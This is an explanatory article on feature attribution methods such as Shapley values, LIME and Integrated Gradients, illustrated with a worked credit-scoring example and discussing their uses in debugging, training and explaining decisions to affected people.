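# What feature attribution methods are for: debugging models, improving training and explaining decisions under the law

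## What feature attribution is and what it is used for

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output. Each method takes one input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and gives every part of it a number for how much that part contributed to the output. Developers use these numbers to look for errors in a model, researchers use them to train better models, and organisations use them to explain automated decisions to the people affected.

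A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. A lender, for instance, can fit one to the records of earlier borrowers. The model takes in what the lender knows about a new applicant, such as income, age and existing debts, and outputs an estimated probability of repayment. The lender refuses the loan if that probability is below a chosen threshold. Each input is a feature of the model, and researchers call the output a prediction even when it isn't about the future. A model that labels a photograph "dog" also makes a prediction. Its features are the pixels, and its output is a score for each possible label.

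*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines feature attribution for a model f that turns an input x with d features into a single number f(x). An attribution method returns d numbers, written φ(f, x), that divide the credit or blame for f(x) among the features. Each number is an attribution score. For a refused applicant, a low income might get a large negative score and a long spell with one employer a small positive one. A feature can only raise or lower an output relative to some reference input, called the baseline, such as an average applicant or an all-black image. With many methods, the scores add up to f(x) minus the output for the baseline, a property known as completeness. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a list of scores means little to a reader who does not know the baseline and the other choices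 behind it.

Feature attribution can give a photograph one score per pixel, which is too many to read as a list. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For a given photograph and label, they computed how strongly a tiny change to each pixel would change the label's score, then drew the results as a heat map called a saliency map. They also entered the maps in a contest for locating objects. The network had not been trained on object locations, yet boxes drawn from the maps missed on only 46.4% of the test images with five guesses allowed, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, so the maps did contain information about position. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a cruder method, covering parts of the photograph to see which ones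 the classifier needed.

An attribution score describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) stress that their explanations account for the label the classifier gave, whether or not it was correct. If a lender's model relies on postcodes, a correct attribution will give the postcode a large score even if postcodes have nothing to do with repayment. Scores also don't usually measure causal effects. Sarpong and Commey note that most methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that interpreting these as the effects of an intervention requires assumptions that researchers rarely state.

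Feature attribution has several origins. By 1988 researchers on probabilistic expert systems were already explaining conclusions by removing pieces of evidence and watching what changed. Around 2010 Baehrens and colleagues proposed a general method for explaining classifiers using the gradient, the rate at which the predicted probability changes as each feature changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains any classifier by varying the input and fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs. In the same year the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its rules on automated decisions about people made the subject relevant to lawyers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argued that the GDPR contained no legally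 binding right to an explanation, but that people should get explanations anyway.

### One output, the whole model, and models simple enough to read

Feature attribution is local, meaning that it explains a single output. A global description covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, for example by ranking the features that matter most on average. The two can disagree, as in a study by Baehrens and colleagues. They trained a model on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features, and computed explanations for 4,512 other compounds. Epoxides, one of these substructures, pushed the prediction towards "causes mutations" in almost all the compounds that contained them, but not in steroids. Toxicologists had reported the same exception in 1983. A global ranking would have listed epoxides as a warning sign without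 showing the exception.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), a paper on explanation design, assigns global explanations to developers and validators, and local ones to the operators of a system and the people it decides about. This division is sensible but too strict, because developers also study local explanations in bulk. Ribeiro and colleagues built a procedure that picks a small, varied set of explained predictions so that a developer can use them to judge the whole model.

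An alternative to explaining a complicated model after training is to train a model simple enough to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for the readable model wherever the stakes are high. She reasons that an explanation that matched a black box everywhere would itself be the model, and nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its reader cannot tell where. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a simple model can imitate COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS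 never does. That model would predict the scores accurately but misrepresent how COMPAS produces them. It would lack faithfulness, the field's term for the match between an explanation and what the model actually computes.

Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. Her claim that simple models lose little accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities like these, including loan applications. She grants that deep networks have brought major gains on images. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that many modern models, such as large language models, have no known readable form, and that explaining them afterwards is often the only option. Rudin's argument about imitation also applies mainly to methods that fit a second model. A gradient is computed from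 the original model, so it cannot depend on a feature the model ignores, but it can still leave out most of what a reader wants to know.

### Counterfactuals, training examples and internal parts

Feature attribution differs from counterfactual explanation, although readers often confuse the two. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Attribution instead divides the output she got among the input features. Neither method can replace the other. An attribution can give income a large negative score without showing how much more income she needed, and the £45,000 figure does not show how much her debts counted against her. One refusal usually has several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues look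 for small changes but think a varied set may help more than the single smallest one. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can be faithful to the model but useless to the applicant, for example if she would have to be younger.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to attribute a single model output. Feature attribution credits parts of the input, data attribution credits examples in the training set, and component attribution credits parts of the model, such as single neurons or whole layers. If a model refused a loan, feature attribution might point to the applicant's income, data attribution to certain past borrowers who defaulted, and component attribution to a group of units inside the network.

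In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) describe data attribution as a way to find out where a model came from. They ask how a prediction would change if one example were removed from the training set. Retraining the model once for every example would take far too long, so they estimate the change mathematically. To check the estimates, they took a simple classifier of handwritten digits, removed the 500 most influential training images one at a time, and retrained it each time. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. They also found that some correctly labelled sevens made the model less confident about another seven, because the model treated the two images as very different.

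Component attribution works on the trained model. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah and colleagues (2024) switched off sets of filters in an image network by setting their weights to zero, and estimated each filter's contribution to a prediction from how the prediction changed.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that feature attribution does not show where in the training data a model learned the features that decide its output, and data attribution does not show which aspects of the training examples mattered. A developer who uses feature attribution to discover that a classifier relies on a watermark still has to find the training images that caused this.

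### Three purposes and their tests

The people who want attribution scores want them for different things, and each purpose has its own test of success.

| Who asks | What they ask | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| A developer | Does the model rely on something it should not? | Finding an error that nobody knew about |
| A researcher training a model | How can the model be made to rely on the right features? | Better accuracy on data unlike the training data |
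| A person affected by a decision | Why was this decided, and is it wrong? | Understanding the decision and being able to challenge it |

Ribeiro and colleagues use a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" to illustrate the developer's problem. The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". "Posting" is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but not in use. Testing did not reveal the problem because the test posts had the same headers.

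That is also why the researcher's test requires unfamiliar data. A model that has stopped using "Posting" may well score lower on the old test posts but higher on posts from elsewhere.

Wachter and colleagues name three aims for explaining a decision to the person affected: to help them understand it, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change for a better result next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes the last aim, called recourse, from contestation. A person seeking recourse takes the refusal as correct and looks for a way to qualify, while a person contesting it considers that it may have been a mistake and looks for evidence to reverse it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang, 2026) similarly holds that to contest a decision, a person must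 get enough information on which to base a demand that it be revoked.

In practice, people use feature attribution much more for debugging than for complying with regulations. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 24 of whom had used feature attribution. Eighteen respondents named debugging as a goal, and three named compliance with regulations. The sample is small and probably favours people who like these tools, but the difference is large. Twenty respondents also wanted to increase trust, but that is a poor measure of whether an explanation method works, because false explanations can increase trust too.

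A method can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, LIME shows that requesting a larger loan *raises* an applicant's chance of approval. This gives a developer a reason to investigate, because the model is probably wrong somewhere near this case. It is much less useful to the applicant, because an error near her case does not show that her own refusal was a mistake, and the lender can admit the oddity and still refuse her.

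Feature attribution can also help the applicant but not the developer. Say a clerk mistyped the applicant's income. If the lender sends her the attribution scores with the recorded values beside them, she can spot the wrong figure and has strong grounds to get the decision reversed. The developer learns nothing about the model, which handled the figure as designed. Such errors are not rare. Rudin notes that if one entry in a hundred has a typing error, more than half of all COMPAS forms, with their 130 inputs, would contain at least one.

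Saliency maps can also help with debugging without explaining a decision. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly identical. A developer who suspects that a classifier is ignoring the animal could learn something from either map, but neither explains why the answer was "husky".

A researcher training a model may not need a readable explanation. Often somebody has already identified the spurious feature, which is the developer's hardest task, and the training procedure can use the scores without anyone looking at them. The method is judged by the model's accuracy on new data. It could do well on that test with scores that are useless to a refused applicant, and a clear letter to the applicant could leave the accuracy unchanged.

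## Methods that change the input: Shapley values and LIME

The most direct way to find out how much a feature contributed to an output is to change the feature and run the model again. Developers only need to send the model inputs and read its outputs to use methods built on this idea, so they can apply them to a formula, a neural network or a product bought from a vendor.

A small credit model is enough to show how they work. A lender scores every applicant with the formula

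score = 500 + 2 · income + 10 · years in job − 20 · missed payments − income · missed payments

where income is in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 560. The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A missed payment costs 50 points at an income of 30,000 and 70 points at 50,000. Equally, an extra thousand of income is worth two points to someone with no missed payments, one point after one missed payment, and nothing after two.

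The applicant earns 30,000, has been in her job for one year and has missed two payments. She scores 470, and the lender refuses her. The baseline is an applicant who earns 50,000, has been in the job for five years and has missed no payments, for a score of 650. An attribution has to account for the difference of −180.

### Replacing one feature at a time

The simplest method gives the applicant the baseline's value for one feature, keeps the others the same and records how the score changes. With no missed payments she would score 570, so missed payments get an attribution of 470 − 570 = −100. With five years in the job she would score 510, so years in job get −40. With an income of 50,000 she would still score 470, so income gets 0. Zeiler and Fergus used a similar method on photographs, covering one patch at a time.

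These scores add up to −140, which leaves 40 points of the difference unexplained because of the interaction between income and missed payments. Starting from the baseline, the lower income alone would take off 40 points, the shorter time in the job 40 and the two missed payments 140, or 220 in total. The applicant is only 180 points below the baseline because her low income takes off nothing more once she has missed two payments. This overlap reduces her total loss by 40 points, and single-feature replacement counts that reduction twice, once when it tests income with the missed payments still in place, and again when it tests missed payments with the low income still in place.

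The method needs only n + 1 runs of the model for n features, and each score correctly gives the effect of changing that feature alone. But it can miss a cause completely. If either of two faults is enough for a refusal, correcting only one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around this problem in 1953, with a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Researchers had already applied his rule to model predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called it SHAP, the name most developers know.

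To compute Shapley values for the credit model, we start from the baseline and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. The change for each feature depends on the order, so we average it over every possible order.

| Order of switching | Income | Years in job | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, years, missed payments | −40 | −40 | −100 |
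| Income, missed payments, years | −40 | −40 | −100 |
| Years, income, missed payments | −40 | −40 | −100 |
| Years, missed payments, income | 0 | −40 | −140 |
| Missed payments, income, years | 0 | −40 | −140 |
| Missed payments, years, income | 0 | −40 | −140 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−20** | **−40** | **−120** |

Every row adds up to −180, so the averages do too, and completeness holds. Years in job gets −40 in every order because it doesn't interact with the other features. Income gets −40 if it comes before missed payments and 0 if it comes after.

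The usual formula groups the orders by which features come before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S of the other features, n is the number of features, and |S| is the size of the subset. The value function v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S precede i. For income, the empty subset has weight 1/3, years alone 1/6, missed payments alone 1/6, and the two together 1/3. Adding income to these subsets changes the output by −40, −40, 0 and 0 respectively, so the weighted sum is again −20.

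Shapley showed that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole difference, which is completeness under an older name.
- Symmetry: two features that have the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two models, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

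Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which is easy to follow on the credit model. The difference of −180 consists of four pieces: −40 from income alone, −40 from years in job alone, −140 from missed payments alone, and +40 that appears only when income and missed payments have both changed. Under the dummy axiom, features outside a piece get no share of it, so each of the first three pieces goes entirely to its own feature. Income and missed payments have the same role in the fourth piece, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them +20. Additivity lets us sum each feature's shares, so income gets −40 + 20 = −20, missed payments get −140 + 20 = −120, and years in job gets −40. Any model can be broken into pieces like these, so no other rule satisfies the axioms.

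A small survey gives mild support to the view that the overlap ought to be split evenly. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) put a similar case to 34 people recruited online. A patient's risk of a disease rises from 20 to 80 when the patient has both a fever and a cough, and the participants had to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. An even split was the most common answer. The support is only mild because the two symptoms played identical roles in the example, so there was little reason to favour one. The survey did not include a pair like income and missed payments, where one feature might seem to make the other irrelevant.

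Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from different conditions. The most useful in practice is consistency, which means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature makes at least as much difference as before in every combination. An older method for decision trees breaks this condition because it uses only the order in which the tree tests the features. In the fever and cough example, the older method gives cough 40 points. If the model then adds ten points of risk for anyone with a cough, the tree tests cough first, and the older method's score for cough falls to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

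### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because n features have 2ⁿ subsets and each subset needs at least one run of the model. Three features need at least 8 runs, and 20 need more than a million. Sarpong and Commey put the limit of exact calculation at about 20 features. One way to reduce the computation is to average over a random sample of orders. The estimate is correct on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders.

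KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the scores together by regression. It fits an additive formula

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

to the model's outputs, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i has the applicant's value and 0 if it has the baseline's. Each subset of size s gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full subset, so the fit has to match the baseline's score and the applicant's score exactly. In between, very small and very large subsets count most. With 15 features, a subset of one has about 1,700 times the weight of a subset of seven.

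Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values. On the credit model, the six subsets between empty and full all have the same weight, and the best-fitting coefficients are −20, −40 and −120. These are exactly the Shapley values, even though the fitted formula is wrong by 20 points on four of the six subsets because no additive formula can reproduce an interaction.

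Fitting the formula to a sample of the subsets reduces computation. *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of such approximations, notes that the estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows, and are exact for a purely additive value function once the sample is varied enough to determine the coefficients. In practice, the sample can be small. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 subsets per explanation, which is more than enough to cover all 128 subsets of seven features but covers at most one in 5,000 of the subsets of twenty.

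The choice of subsets therefore matters, and the most effective popular estimators draw them in pairs, each subset together with its complement. The credit model shows why this helps. It outputs 610 with only income at the applicant's value, and 470 with only the other two features at her values. The additive formula is 20 points too high both times, so subtracting one output from the other cancels the error. The difference of 140 must equal income's score minus the other two scores. All three scores add up to −180, so four runs of the model are enough to give income's exact score of −20.

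*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that Shapley values depend only on differences of this kind, and introduces an estimator that fits only those differences. In the paper's benchmark, it was the most accurate estimator when the sample was large. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. Its version with interactions between two features is equivalent to ordinary KernelSHAP with paired samples, so developers who draw samples in pairs already have that improvement. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (Aanes, 2026) stops the sampler from drawing the same subset twice, but the results were similar to those of an existing software package that allows repeats.

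Lenders often use models made of decision trees, and TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for these models without sampling subsets. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features, such as whether income is above 40,000, and ends in a leaf that holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. The slow way to compute Shapley values is to send the applicant down each tree once for every subset of features. When the tree tests a feature outside the subset, the calculation follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way.

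Lundberg, Erion and Lee's algorithm follows all the subsets down each tree at once. At each branch, it records the share of subsets of each size that would reach it, because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size. Because Shapley values are additive, the scores for the trees can be added. For T trees with at most L leaves, a depth of at most D and M features, the number of steps falls from the order of T·L·2ᴹ to T·L·D². Lundberg, Erion and Lee report explaining an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

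### LIME

The simple model that LIME fits is called a surrogate, and it only has to imitate the original model close to the applicant. For a table of numbers such as a loan application, the method works as follows:

1. Create many artificial applicants by making random changes to the real one.
2. Run the model on each of them and record the output.
3. Give each artificial applicant a weight that shrinks with distance from the real one.
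4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted outputs, usually limited to a few features, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, the explanation is the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

L measures how badly g approximates the model f on the artificial inputs z. Ω penalises complexity, and in the original version it limits g to at most K features. D is a distance, and the kernel width σ determines the size of the neighbourhood.

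For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues replace the model's own features with parts a person can recognise. The surrogate's inputs then record only whether each word is present, or whether each patch of the photograph is visible or greyed out. The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. For example, they note that showing and hiding patches cannot explain why a classifier calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro". With 5,000 samples, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a large ensemble of trees, and about ten minutes to explain one from an image network.

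For the credit model the answer can be worked out by hand. Suppose the artificial applicants differ from the real one by a in income, b in years and c in missed payments. Their score is

470 + 0·a + 10·b − 50·c − a·c

If the changes are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the product a·c is positive as often as negative, so a linear fit cannot capture it. The weights are then 0 for income, 10 for years in job and −50 for missed payments, which are also the gradients of the score at the applicant's position.

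The weights are rates, so they don't add up to −180. One more missed payment would lower her score by 50 points, and one more year in the job would raise it by 10. The weight of zero for income matches the result of single-feature replacement but not the Shapley value of −20. These results don't contradict each other. For someone with two missed payments, a slightly higher income changes nothing, but the Shapley value also counts the orders in which her income falls before the missed payments are added, and in those orders income affects the score.

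The width of the neighbourhood happens not to affect these weights. It would matter a great deal if the lender's system returned only "approved" or "refused", because LIME would then have to explain the decision instead of the score. Suppose the artificial applicants are all within 5,000 of her income, one year of her time in the job and one missed payment of her two. The best of them scores 535, so all are refused, the surrogate is flat, and every feature gets a weight of zero. If the range is widened to two missed payments, some applicants are approved, and LIME can then explain the same refusal with nonzero weights.

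A developer can't avoid the problem by always choosing a wide neighbourhood. According to teaching slides by SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, a wide neighbourhood includes distant points that should not count, while a narrow one may leave so few points that the surrogate fits noise. *Green LIME* (2025) calls a reasonable width "difficult, if not impossible" to specify when nobody knows the shape of the model's decision surface, which is usually why people want an explanation.

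LIME's random sampling can make its explanations differ between runs. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this variation among LIME's main limitations, and SLDS LMU's *LIME and Sampling* compares two runs that differ only in their random seed. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples get little weight. In the credit model, income's true value is zero, but the sign an applicant sees depends on chance. Income gets a small positive weight if a run draws more artificial applicants with one missed payment than with three, and a small negative weight if it draws more with three. More samples shrink the error, but the 2026 study that used 200 samples for KernelSHAP also used 200 for LIME, far fewer than the original 5,000.

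*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many proposed improvements to LIME, including variants that choose the samples more carefully, estimate how many are needed for a stable explanation, or replace the linear surrogate with a decision tree. A tree can follow a curved boundary better than a linear model, but it is less simple. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists instability and the tuning of the neighbourhood as LIME's weaknesses.

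At the least, a developer should check how well the surrogate imitates the model. In *Model Interpretation*, Dandl, Biecek and colleagues do this on real German credit data with a method closely related to LIME. Their model gives one applicant a 60.1% probability of being a good risk. A surrogate with two features gives 64.5%, and across the applicant and his nine nearest neighbours it is off by 11 percentage points on average. They accept this as good agreement, but an error of that size could easily change whether a lender approves a loan.

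They also compute Shapley values for Charlie, comparing him with the average prediction of 69.6%. In both methods, his lack of a checking account counts heavily against him. The methods disagree on whether the loan's 12-month length helps or hurts him. It has a small negative effect in the surrogate but is among the strongest points in his favour in the Shapley values. Longer loans are riskier in this model, so the likely reason is that the surrogate compares his loan with one of no length, while the Shapley values compare it with the average loan, which is longer than his.

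### Correlated features

All these methods mix values from different people into combinations that may not exist. Suppose the lender adds age to the credit model, the applicant is 22, and the baseline is a 50-year-old with 25 years in the job. The Shapley calculation then uses the model's score for a 22-year-old with 25 years in the job. If LIME adds random noise to each number separately, it will produce applicants with 1.4 missed payments. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that some of these combinations may be physically impossible. A hand-written formula still gives sensible answers for such inputs, but a trained model has never seen them, so its output can be almost anything, and that output goes into the attribution scores.

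With Shapley values, the developer controls this by choosing the value function v(S). The interventional version fixes the features in S at the applicant's values and fills in the others from a reference group, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. The single baseline used for the credit model is its simplest case. The conditional version averages the output over people who share the applicant's values for the features in S, so a 22-year-old is combined only with the careers of 22-year-olds. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only if the features are independent.

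Conditional values avoid impossible applicants, but they can give a score to a feature that the model never uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose a model approves everyone with a high income, rejects everyone else and ignores home ownership. Half of all applicants have a high income, and 90% of them own a home, compared with 10% of the other applicants. For an applicant with a high income who owns a home, the model's output is 1, while the average is 0.5. The interventional values are 0.5 for income and 0 for the home. Under the conditional version, knowing that she owns a home raises the expected output to 0.9, so the values are 0.3 for income and 0.2 for the home. The dummy axiom still holds for the value function, but it no longer guarantees a score of zero for a feature that the model doesn't use.

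Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether that is a mistake depends on the use. Interventional values are true to the model, while conditional values are true to the patterns in the data, and a different choice worked better in each of their two test cases, credit risk and biological discovery. For an applicant refused a loan, the interventional version seems right, because it would be false to tell her that her home counted when the model ignores it. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also recommends this version for someone who wants to see which features directly raise the chance of a loan.

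An auditor may have good reason to want the opposite. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, where a lender discriminates by neighbourhood. If a model uses postcodes but not race, the interventional value for race will be zero, while a conditional value can reveal that postcode is acting as a proxy for race. The same paper finds serious difficulties with both kinds of value. Conditional values require a second model of how the features are related, which can be wrong. Interventional values depend on how the original model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data.

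*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds the interventional version much simpler to estimate, which is partly why practitioners have leaned towards it. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages, but to compute them with KernelSHAP they assume that the features are independent, which turns the calculation into the interventional one. LIME has no equivalent choice built in, and *Regional Explanations* notes that LIME's usual sampling ignores dependence between features.

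The SHAP library's tree explainer offers both an interventional setting and a path-dependent one, which approximates the conditional version using the number of training examples that reached each branch. By default, it selects the setting automatically, while another library, shapiq, defaults to the path-dependent setting. Two developers using different libraries with their default settings can therefore give the same applicant different reasons for the same refusal.

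## Methods that work backwards through the network

Replacing features one at a time takes at least one run of the model per feature, which is slow for a photograph with 10,000 pixels or more. Gradient methods can score all the pixels together, and Zhang and colleagues point out that they need only one or a few forward and backward passes through the network. The forward pass computes the network's output, and the backward pass calculates, layer by layer, how that output depends on the inputs. Software for the backward pass is usually already in place, because training a neural network uses the same calculation.

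These methods require access to the inside of the network, so a bank can't use them on a vendor's product that returns only a score. They don't suit decision trees either, because a tree's output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero between them.

### The gradient

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the output's rate of change with feature i. In the credit model, it is 2 − (missed payments) for income, 10 for years in job, and −20 − (income) for missed payments. For the refused applicant, these are 0, 10 and −50, the same as LIME's weights.

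Simonyan and colleagues justify using the gradient as an approximation. For images very close to a given photograph, the label's score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, and the gradients are the weights. Their saliency maps show only the size of each gradient, so a pixel that is bright in the map may count for or against the label.

The gradient misleads where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though reducing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A lender would have the same problem if its formula counted years in the job only up to five. An applicant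 with eight years would get a gradient of zero for a feature that had earned her 50 points.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows how an image network's output levels off as a photograph fades in from black. The output for the correct label climbs at first but is almost flat long before the photograph reaches full brightness, so pixels that the network depends on heavily can have tiny gradients in the finished photograph.

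Gradients are also noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed a photograph so slightly that nobody could see the difference. The network gave it the same label throughout, but the gradients for a single pixel swung sharply. They therefore make several copies of the photograph, add different random noise to each, and average the gradients:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂xᵢ

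Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference, so a map takes about 50 forward and backward passes. After inspecting 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient, but this is weak evidence that the maps are faithful to the network. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing removes accurate information. Smoothing also helps little where the network's output is flat, because if it is flat around every noisy copy, the average gradient is still zero.

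### Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which is different from how much that input contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments. One returns 1.05 dollars per dollar and the other 10, so the second has the larger gradient. But an investor who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second got 105,000 from the first and only 10,000 from the second. She needs the gradients to decide where to put the next dollar, but to explain the present total she has to multiply each gradient by the amount invested.

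That product, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, is called gradient times input, and it takes one forward and one backward pass. It implicitly compares the input with a baseline of zero. For the applicant it gives 0 for income, 10 for years in job and −100 for missed payments, a total of −90. Her score of 470 is 30 points below the 500 that an applicant with zeros everywhere would get, so completeness fails. Multiplying the gradient instead by her difference from the usual baseline (an income of 50,000, five years in the job and no missed payments) gives 0, −40 and −100. These are the same values as single-feature replacement gives, and they leave the same 40 points unattributed.

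Sundararajan and colleagues solve both problems, the flat output and the missing points, by averaging the gradient over a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the credit model, the halfway point is an applicant who earns 40,000, has three years in the job and has missed one payment. The gradient for income falls steadily from 2 to 0 along the path, so it averages 1. Multiplying this by the income difference of −20 gives a score of −20. The gradient for missed payments goes from −70 to −50, and its average of −60 times the difference of 2 gives −120. For years in the job, an average gradient of 10 times a difference of −4 gives −40.

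| Method | Income | Years in job | Missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 10 | −50 | not meaningful |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 10 | −100 | −90 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 0 | −40 | −100 | −140 |
| Integrated Gradients | −20 | −40 | −120 | −180 |

The two answers for income, 0 and −20, are both right, as they were for LIME and Shapley values. The −20 means that earning 20,000 less than the baseline lowered her score, and the 0 means that raising her income now would not change it. If the lender reported only the −20, she might find a job that pays 50,000, apply again with both missed payments still on her record, and score 470 again. She would not learn that her income had counted against her if the lender reported only the 0.

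The gradient isn't a reliable guide to recourse either, because it describes only the effect of small changes to her inputs. Suppose one missed payment drops off her record, raising her score to 520. Income now counts again, and another 40,000 a year would get her the loan.

Integrated Gradients gives this applicant exactly her Shapley values. Each order of switching features traces a path from the baseline to the applicant that changes one feature at a time. Shapley values average over all these paths, while Integrated Gradients follows a straight line that changes all the features together. The two methods agree here because the credit model's only interaction is a product of two features, and both methods split the joint effect evenly between them.

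Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different scores for other interactions. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first number is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. Shapley values give each number one half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values, but Shapley values also give such features equal scores, by averaging over many paths.

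In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. The approximation can be checked using completeness, which requires the applicant's attributions to add up to −180. With 20 steps, the formula in the original paper gives −19, −40 and −119, which add up to −178. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% on most networks, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) started at 300 steps and allowed up to 30,000 for a single image. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT, a related method that estimates the average gradient in a single backward pass, usually comes close to Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT fails when a network multiplies features together, as the credit model does.

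### What counts as absence in an image

The baseline for a loan application can be a typical approved applicant. For an image, it should show no object. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, partly because networks give it a score near zero for most labels.

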